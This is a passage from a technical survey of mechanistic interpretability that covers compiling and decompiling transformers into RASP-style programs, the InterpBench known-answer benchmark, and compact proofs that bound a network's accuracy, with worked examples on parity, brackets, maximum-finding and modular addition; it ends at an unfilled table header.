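where c is a constant in the weights. With c = 1, the probability that the network gives to a string with an odd number of ones is 0.5038 at n = 10 and 0.5000004 at n = 1,000. Its cross-entropy, a measure of how far the probabilities are from the right answers, approaches 1 bit per string, which is what random guessing scores. Chiang and Cholak trace this to a lemma by Hahn: changing one input symbol changes the output of such a transformer by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, yet one symbol is enough to reverse the parity.

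Rounding turns the low confidence into errors. When stored as a 32-bit number, the probability rounds to exactly one half for every even n above 4,096, and the network wrongly rejects strings with an odd number of ones. In theory, normalization can fix this by scaling s to a fixed size. But practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which means the confidence still falls on long strings.

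Training did not find this solution. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors, then tried many other settings, but none learned parity. To see why, they varied only the weight that computes k/n in the exact solution. The loss oscillated so rapidly near the weight's correct value that gradient descent would have trouble recovering the solution even from a nearby start.

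The position vectors contain i/n, so they change with the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, remove this dependence by adding a third layer. They use position values of the form

> p(i) = i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1)

The average of p(1), …, p(n) is f(n), so an attention head that weights all positions equally can compute any function f of the length. With f large enough, the last attention layer can pick out position k among n positions. The same network weights and position vectors then work at every length, but the values in those vectors grow without limit, so no fixed-precision device can store them all. Shaw and colleagues' program with relative positions avoids the growing precision but needs more passes.

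### Training networks that convert to code

A compiler needs an existing program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead train a transformer under constraints that guarantee it can be converted into a program. Each variable has its own coordinates. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a learned table determines which key matches each query. The head attends to the nearest matching position. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

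Gradient descent can't handle such all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them toward single options. After training, the researchers keep the most probable option for each choice and automatically convert the network into Python code. The code computes the same function as the network by construction, but it may still be incorrect.

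Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the method on nine tasks, with 240 training runs for each. Some results for the best networks:

| Task | Output symbols correct | Whole outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets of two kinds | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
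| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Better training data raised the share of addition outputs that were entirely correct to 76.3%. Sharpening a network's mixtures into definite choices can lower accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network whose choices were still mixtures got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right.

Even the histogram program, which had a perfect score, makes an error. Given seven copies of the number 4, it counts seven correctly but answers six, because no training example had the answer seven and the program has no label for it. Lee and colleagues found the error with a solver that searches for counterexamples. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

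This check proves the five networks correct up to length seven. They cannot be correct at every length, because the correct answer for eight copies of the number 4 is eight, which again has no label. The positions a program covers can also limit input length. Friedman and colleagues print a program whose first attention rule lists positions 0 to 9 one by one and doesn't cover position 10.

### Known answers for interpretability methods

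So far, compiled networks have been used to prove that some weights implement the algorithm. They can also be used to test interpretability methods, because researchers know in advance what a method should find. Raw Tracr networks are too easy a test, since most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own direction. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on them as a minimum requirement.

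For a more realistic test, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to have known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. A circuit is the set of components that compute the output. During training, they ran both the compiled network and the new one on two inputs, copied a circuit component's values from one input's run into the other's within each network, and penalized the new network if its output differed from the compiled network's. They also copied values between runs for the new network's components outside the circuit and penalized any change in its output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the answers.

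They then scored five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although earlier tests on circuits found by hand showed no significant difference between them. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version showed no statistically significant difference from ACDC. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to gradient-based methods because these networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained.

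The circuits that InterpBench provides as known answers have only been tested. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed every intervention on a random validation set, which doesn't prove that the circuit is correct on other inputs. Some outputs changed when they set components outside the circuit to zero. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though researchers widely consider zeroing an unreliable test.

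Other groups have built on these networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits, to score explanations by language-model agents. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They made 100 networks from each program with Gupta and colleagues' technique, then used internal vectors to judge whether two networks use the same algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. They report accuracy above 96% for all 600 networks, so a network may count as an implementation of an algorithm and still give some wrong answers.

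In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models received a game's source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it. Ordinary programs written by the same models played better. One of the networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. These networks could also serve as test cases.

### Why correct compiled weights don't certify trained ones

Let C be a compiled network with a proof that it meets the specification, and M a trained network of the same shape. The existence of C rules out one reason why M might fail, namely that no network of that shape can do the task. To show that M is correct, someone still has to prove that

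> M(x) = C(x) for every input x of every length

This is the original problem with C in place of A. Having transformers on both sides helps a little. For the fixed-precision transformers that Henry and colleagues study, agreement on all inputs up to a computable length proves agreement at every length, but that length is far too great to test. For the larger class of transformers that match C-RASP, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two transformers agree on all inputs.

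Comparing a trained network's weights with compiled ones doesn't settle whether it implements the same algorithm, because very different weights can compute the same function. Lindner and colleagues saw training change a network's internal workings even when it started from compiled weights. They compressed a compiled sorting network by training only a projection onto fewer coordinates, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, while the compiled network used one coordinate per position.

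Conversely, nearly identical weights can behave differently on long inputs. Chiang and Cholak show this with the task of checking whether a string starts with a 1. In their hand-built network, every position except the first contributes exactly zero, so the first position's shrinking share of attention on longer strings cannot make the answer wrong. Training is unlikely to produce exact zeros. Suppose the other positions do contribute, and the first has an attention score of 5 while the rest have 0. The network is then right on every string of up to 148 letters, but wrong on a 1 followed by 148 zeros. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of about ten letters, accuracy at length 1,000 was hardly better than guessing.

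Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments show that training can also produce a different algorithm. They trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits. In theory, those with shared layers and enough passes could have learned the program that works from left to right. Instead, all of them behaved like a program that counts the ones in a single step, the shortcut that Anil and colleagues had described. The models handled some longer strings but failed on those with more ones than any training string.

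To explain such failures, Shaw and colleagues remove every rule and condition that a program doesn't need on the training data. The counting program loses its rules for counts above 20, while the left-to-right program with relative positions still works at every length. They prove that if the training data leave part of a program unused, some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting any training prediction. Even when the data fully determine a program, training may not find it. After trimming, the left-to-right program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, yet the trained networks behaved like the counting program, which needs fewer layers. This is evidence against predicting a trained network's behaviour from the shortest program that fits the data, at least when length is measured in ALTA rules.

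Using the compiled weights themselves avoids the equivalence proof. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes how to insert exact circuits into a pretrained language model without gradient training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) gives a host model extra layers that exactly reproduce a smaller trained network's calculations. As with an external tool, a proof about such a component would not cover how the host uses it. For networks whose weights all come from ordinary training, the remaining option is to work backwards from the weights to a program, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

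## Reverse engineering trained networks into programs

Researchers first worked backwards from weights on tasks small enough to take apart by hand. The best known is modular addition: given a and b, find the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and worked out its method. The network places each number at an angle on several circles and adds the angles, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Each circle then contributes to the score of a candidate answer c in proportion to

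> cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine reaches its maximum when c is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn a different method from the same data. These networks average the two points on each circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies close to the centre when the points are nearly opposite each other, so each circle's contribution becomes

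> |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on a − b, and this dependence identifies the method. Small changes in a network's settings could switch it from one method to the other.

There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so a computer can check every answer without any knowledge of the method.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can also fit the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid.

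Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could search through the candidate explanations. One of them has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers tried both of the usual strategies on it:

- They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR by itself. Then they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations.
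- They started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. With only two candidate algorithms they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A hand-made XOR network shows how two labellings can both fit:

```
h1 = ReLU(x - y + 1)      h2 = ReLU(y - x + 1)
g1 = ReLU(h1 - h2)        g2 = ReLU(h2 - h1)
output = (g1 + g2) / 2
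```

| x | y | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If h1 and h2 count as "on" only when they equal 2, then h1 means "x and not y", h2 means "y and not x", and the next layer copies them. If they count as "on" when they are 1 or more, then h1 means "x or not y", h2 means "y or not x", and g1 turns on when h1 is on and h2 is off. Both labellings are consistent with every activation on all four inputs.

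When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so richer tasks may allow fewer explanations. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

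An all-length certificate can use any one of the explanations, as long as somebody proves that its outputs match the network's at every input length. The usual tests don't prove this.

Sun and Toneva compare two networks without needing to know which algorithm either uses. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

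On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 model family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. Researchers might therefore be able to study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. A correctness proof would not transfer this way, because the score is a statistical comparison of vectors on a sample of 200 sentences.

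### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Circuits usually describe a network on inputs of one length or one template. In 2026, Huang and colleagues published a decompilation method that instead produces a program that applies to inputs of many lengths. The program is in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which, unlike other versions of RASP, keeps the transformer's softmax. The method applies to transformers built like GPT-2, with a table of position vectors.

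Step 1 rewrites the network without changing what it computes. At the start, the vector at each position is the sum of a letter vector and a position vector, so multiplying a query from position i by a key from position j gives four terms:

> score = (letter i, letter j) + (letter i, position j) + (position i, letter j) + (position i, position j)

Each term is an entry in a table that anyone can calculate from the weights. The first table has a row and a column for every letter, and each entry gives how strongly one letter attends to another, such as an "a" to a "b". A person can read this table without knowing what any individual neuron does.

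The head's output splits in the same way, because averaging sums of letter and position vectors gives the same result as averaging the letters and the positions separately and then applying the matrices. D-RASP uses *select* for the tables and *aggregate* for the averages, as RASP does. It also has *element_wise_op* for feed-forward layers and *project* for turning variables into scores for the next symbol.

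Layer normalization divides each vector by the spread of its entries, which varies from vector to vector, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Step 1 therefore assumes that multiplying by a constant can replace the division. Huang and colleagues prove by induction on the layers that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. The theorem covers every input up to the transformer's maximum length, beyond which the transformer has no position vectors.

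The resulting program can be enormous. For a network with four layers of four heads each, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000. Every head also needs a line for each pair of variables available to it, so the last layer alone takes about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

Step 2 makes the program short enough to read. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. A constant vector replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. They work from coarse connections to fine ones, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. During this training, they also fit the constants that replace layer normalization.

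They then try to replace the remaining parts with simple primitives from a library. A *select* table might be replaced with "attend to the same letter" or "attend to the previous position", and a feed-forward layer with "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive fits a table, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of sampled inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They accept a decompilation if some program reaches 90%, and they select the shortest program that does.

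### Brackets up to four deep

One of the extracted programs comes from a one-layer network trained on balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. After each letter, the network has to mark every symbol that may come next, including the end of the string. The program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
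logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it gives equal weight to all positions so far and computes the shares of a's, b's and the start symbol. The second line turns these shares into three scores. The last two lines pass the scores on and convert them into a yes or no for each symbol.

| String so far | Share of start symbol | Share of a | Share of b | Allowed next |
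|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| aaaab | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | a, b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | a, end |

The start symbol occurs exactly once, so dividing another symbol's share by the start symbol's share gives that symbol's count. Huang and colleagues describe the second line as three rules: an a may come next if the a's exceed the b's by less than four times the number of start symbols, a b may come next if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if there are equally many a's and b's.

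With these rules, the program is correct at every length. The current depth is the difference between the numbers of a's and b's, and the rules allow exactly the symbols that keep it between 0 and 4 and let the string end at 0. But the second line of the extracted program still contains a feed-forward network instead of these rules, because no primitive fitted. The researchers inferred the rules from the network's outputs on sample inputs.

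The difference could matter on long strings. Suppose the feed-forward network decides whether an a may follow by computing

> 3.5·(share of start symbol) − (share of a) + (share of b)

and allowing it if the result is positive. After n letters, the result is 0.5/(n + 1) at depth 3 and −0.5/(n + 1) at depth 4, so the decision is right at every length. If training leaves a stray constant of 0.001 in this sum, every decision is still right on strings of up to 499 letters. After 500 letters at depth 4, the result is slightly above zero and the network allows a fifth opening bracket.

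Huang and colleagues point to a related risk in their program for brackets nested at most two deep. Its attention gives a's and b's unequal weights, and earlier research found that such imbalance may cause errors on very long inputs. The program made no errors in their tests on inputs of up to 150 letters.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they selected the network that generalized best to longer inputs. The selected networks generalized on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and all eight could be decompiled. The networks for the other three tasks (parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols) did not generalize and could not be decompiled.

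The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines: compute the share of each letter, use the shares as scores, and apply softmax. Huang and colleagues got essentially the same three lines from a one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, and from the four-layer network, whose full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

The result was weaker for formal languages. Networks generalized on 14 of the 17, and the method decompiled the networks for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. The flip-flop language, which has no C-RASP program, was one of the five on which a network generalized but the method failed. Transformers had failed on it in the 2024 study of length generalization, but this time a network scored 100% at every tested length. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may not have been hard enough, unlike the sparse strings that Liu and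 colleagues designed. If so, the failed decompilation was better evidence than the perfect score of whether the network generalizes.

They also trained ten copies of a network for each of the eight generalizing tasks, with different random starting weights:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
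| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse, no symbol repeated | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting from a to b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two properties usually occur together, but neither guarantees the other. Different networks trained on the same task can also yield different programs, as with modular addition.

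This is good evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conjecture that networks generalize when they learn short programs. It is more direct than earlier evidence, which compared test scores with whether a program existed and did not examine the networks' internals. However, the networks here are small, and each was trained on only one task.

### Python code from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are easier to convert because they have a running state. Weiss and colleagues extracted finite automata from them in 2017. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes further and automatically produces Python code. Its method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task. It then replaces the weights with simpler ones that give the same outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

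Next it collects the network's state vectors on the training data. If the vectors form clusters, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats each grid point as a list of whole numbers. It then converts the network's update rule into a lookup table and, in the last stage, searches for a short formula that fits the table.

For binary addition, 10,000 state vectors fell into four tight clusters, which stand for two bits. The extracted program updates them with two formulas:

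```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the usual method of adding with a carry, which Lan and colleagues' evolved network also uses.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on which a recurrent network had reached 100% accuracy. It sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. It also failed on majority tasks, where the network stores information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

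Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. Their proof covers only the Python program, whereas Lan and colleagues' proof covers the network's own weights. Because of the rounding, the program and the network can give different results on long inputs. Suppose a network keeps a running total that it multiplies by 0.9999 at each step, and MIPS rounds this weight to 1. Over 20 steps, the length of the longest lists in the benchmark, the network loses only 0.2% of an early entry. After 6,932 steps it has lost more than half, while the program still counts the entry in full.

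A region-by-region proof, like the one Weiss and colleagues' automata would need, could in principle close this gap. For the adder, it would cover only 16 transitions, one for each combination of four clusters and four possible pairs of digits. Extracting a program from a transformer doesn't reduce the problem to such a list, because a transformer has no running state.

### Why a 90% match is not a certificate

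A decompiled program can disagree with the network on one sampled input in ten and still count as a success. The samples are also random and no longer than 150 symbols, so even a perfect match would not prove that the program and the network agree on rare or longer inputs.

The theorem behind step 1 doesn't prove that the final program matches the trained network, because step 2 changes the function. Closing gates, fixing the normalization constants, refitting feed-forward layers and substituting primitives each change the network slightly. Across the networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled, average match accuracy was 93% after the first round of pruning, which includes replacing layer normalization, and 95% at the end. Two of the printed programs dropped below the 90% threshold when primitives replaced learned parts. The program for interleaved majorities fell from 92% to 80%, and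 one of the counting programs from 94% to 86%.

The program for the most frequent letter is easy to prove correct at every length in exact arithmetic, because the letter that occurs most often has the largest share and so gets the highest score. But the one-layer network it came from got only 98.4% right on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. Because the network is sometimes wrong, the proof that the program is always right shows that the two are not equivalent.

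### What would close the gap

A certificate for the network needs a proof about the program and a proved bound on how far the network's scores can differ from the program's. Suppose that for every input x of up to N letters and every possible answer c,

> | network's score for c − program's score for c | ≤ ε

and that the program always gives the right answer a score more than 2ε above any other. The network can lower the right answer's score by at most ε and raise a wrong one's by at most ε, so the right answer still wins. The network is then correct on every input of up to N letters.

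The proof about the program is often the easier half, as the programs for brackets and for the most frequent letter suggest. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs without positions define exactly the same functions as C-RASP if results are rounded to a fixed number of places and the parameters are logarithms of fractions (or minus infinity). An existing model checker such as Kind 2 might therefore be able to verify such a program after translation.

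The other half requires a bound for each change made in step 2. Take the program for the most frequent letter, and suppose the only change was to remove terms of at most 0.001 in size from the attention scores. The program counts all letters equally. The network may give one letter up to e^0.002, or about 1.002002, times the weight of another. If the most frequent letter occurs k + 1 times and another occurs k times, the network still ranks them correctly as long as

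> (k + 1)/k > 1.002002

which holds for k up to 499. This would prove the network correct on every string of up to 1,000 letters that has a single most frequent letter. On a string with 501 a's and 500 b's, it might answer b. A real network would need further bounds for the other changes, including upper and lower bounds on the spread that layer normalization divides by.

For the bracket program, an ordinary verifier might be able to check the second line. Its inputs are three shares that add up to one, however long the string is. The verifier would have to prove, for instance, that the score for a is positive at depths up to 3 and negative at depth 4. It could cover all strings of up to N letters at once by assuming that the start symbol's share is at least 1/(N + 1). It could not drop this assumption, because the shares for depths 3 and 4 approach the same point as strings get longer, and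 a continuous function can't be both positive and negative at that point.

Some programs don't have this problem. One extracted program handles strings of a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, with at least one of each. It decides what may come next from the current letter alone, so the gap between right and wrong answers doesn't shrink as the string grows. A single error bound that holds at every length would then be enough for every length the network accepts.

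## Proofs built from an understanding of the mechanism

Turning a decompiled program into a certificate requires a proof of how far the network can differ from the program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) work with the network directly, using what they have learned about its mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A compact proof takes far less computation than running the network on every input.

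### The form of the theorem

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that reads a network's weights and computes a number. The second is an ordinary mathematical argument that this number is never too high:

> for all weights M′, C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′ on inputs drawn from D

Running C on a particular network M gives a number b. The record of that run, together with the argument, proves that M's accuracy is at least b. The argument is short compared with the record, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations C performs.

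Two choices of C are trivial. C can return 0 for every network, which is a true but useless (vacuous) bound, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. Understanding the mechanism helps in designing a C between these extremes. If that understanding is wrong, the bound gets weaker but the theorem stays true, because the argument holds for all weights.

### The largest of four numbers

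Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to check exhaustively, and average accuracy is 99.92%.

The head's attention score for a number rises by about 1.236 for each increase of 1 in the number, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list 5, 9, 8, 3, the 9 gets about 77% of the attention and the 8 about 22%. Each number the head attends to then mainly raises its own score as an answer. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but these are very rarely the largest of four. A number's position in the list has little effect.

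The first compact proof uses the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. If we ignore position and fix the largest number, the last number and a wrong answer, each number in the list adds its own term to a sum. The wrong answer scores higher than the right one exactly when this sum is positive. If the sum is positive for a list whose other two numbers are 5 and 3, it stays positive when we replace whichever has the smaller term with a copy of the other. The network therefore also fails on the list with two 5s or the list with two 3s. If it is right on both of those, it must be right on the mixed list.

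The proof only has to cover about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the least favourable order for each. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

A sub-cubic proof uses too little computation to go through all the triples. It relies on small numbers getting little attention. Each case has a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and the proof covers only lists in which every number below the largest is lower by at least that gap. The bound for these lists allows the lower numbers to push the network toward a wrong answer as much as any numbers in that range could. All other lists count as errors, and these make up about 6.9% of lists for one network that Gross and colleagues examined closely.

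| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds on attention and on the last number's direct effect | 2^21 | 0.283 |

The averaging trick improves a lower bound on the sum of two quantities that depend on the same variable. Suppose one is y and the other is 10 − y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives only 0. Moving the average part of one quantity into the other before taking minimums removes most of this gap.

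The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The networks are right on the lists that make up this difference, but the cubic proof can't establish that. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely.

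Random tests would give a tighter estimate of the average, with a small risk of error. Unlike tests, the proofs divide the inputs into groups and certify whole groups, so they identify particular lists on which the network cannot fail. They can therefore also be used for other distributions, although the bound may be poor if most of the probability falls in uncertified groups.

### Why small errors become large bounds

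The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the simple patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of two numbers one step apart in size typically differ by about 7, so the noise is too small to cancel a typical difference.

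To find the figure of 1.85, though, one has to multiply out the matrices, which is the expense that the shortest proofs avoid. A proof that bounds each matrix separately has to allow for the worst way that their errors could combine. The largest factors by which the four noise matrices can stretch a vector are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which gives a bound of 43 on the difference between two scores. Other methods do better or worse:

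| Method | Bound on the noise | Steps in size that it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0 |
| Multiply out some, bound the rest | 5.67 | 0 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Row-by-row bound, one matrix at a time | 97 | 13 |
| Sum of squares of each matrix's entries | 2,732 | all 63 |

With the last bound, the proof can no longer use the fact that larger numbers get more attention, even though the network's behaviour hasn't changed. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of the typical case, but the result would not be a proof in the sense used here.

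Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is a trained dictionary of features that reconstructs a network's internal vectors at many layers at once. If ε_l is the proved error after layer l, then

> ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + (new error in layer l)

where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 1, the bound after ten layers is 1,023.

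Most of the experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were vacuous for the full model, but not within a single feed-forward layer. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing this overlap during training raised the leading feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction, so better dictionaries may tighten the bounds somewhat. The method currently removes the need to write each proof by hand, but errors still accumulate.

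### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to settle the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe between two teams. The networks receive two permutations of five items, x and y, and must output their combination, written xy. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

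In the new explanation, the network represents the five items by evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, or by similar sets of points, which every permutation rearranges. An ideal network of this kind gives a candidate answer z a score that depends only on

> x⁻¹ z y⁻¹

where x⁻¹ undoes x. This expression is the permutation that leaves everything in place exactly when z = xy. The ideal network therefore handles all 14,400 inputs in the same way, and running it once shows by how much the right answer wins on every input.

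The proof program builds the ideal network from the real one's weights. For each input, it then tries to prove that the real network's scores differ from the ideal network's by less than the ideal network's winning margin. Decompiled programs still lack this step.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and the accuracy it proved averaged 50.4%. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but proved nothing for many others. Inspection showed that 45% of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the required neurons. For the remaining 55%, the average bound was 91.7%.

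A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, in which neurons respond to certain families of permutations, gave a bound of 0% for every network. That explanation had passed tests in which researchers changed a network's internal values. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that the explanation could not describe, and the results still supported the explanation, so the tests were weak evidence for it. They also caution against reading too much into the 0%, since someone might find a less wasteful way to turn the same explanation into a proof. A tight bound, however, strongly supports an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, partly because they account for both accuracy and simplicity.

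### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Feed-forward layers are harder to compress, and even the well-studied networks for modular addition had one that nobody had explained. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined networks that add two numbers modulo 59 by the "pizza" method, in which the network averages points on circles. The layer has to double an angle, and it turns out to do so by approximating an integral:

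> ∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k sets the frequency. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one thin rectangle under the curve. The neuron's incoming weights set an angle φ, its outgoing weights use almost exactly 2φ, and the size of its weights sets the rectangle's width.

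This bounds the error of the layer's non-linear part without evaluating any of the 3,481 input pairs, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of weights. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bound on the relative error is between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05.

The bound is this loose because the proof assumes that the curve always changes as fast as it can between neighbouring neurons' angles, and that all the resulting errors are in the same direction. In the network, the rectangles often overestimate on one stretch and underestimate on the next, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently. They trained 151 networks, and where the explanation fitted well, the median bound on relative error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method. These bounds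 cover only one layer's output, and a relative error of 0.40 may still be too large to prove that the network's answers are right.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Another approach uses a verifier to find the bounds. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that reproduce a network's output while all other components are held constant. The usual method removes components one at a time as long as the circuit still agrees with the network on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the given ones.

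They compared the two methods on small image classifiers. "Robust" means that the circuit agrees with the network throughout the region:

| Images | Robust, sampling | Robust, proof | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
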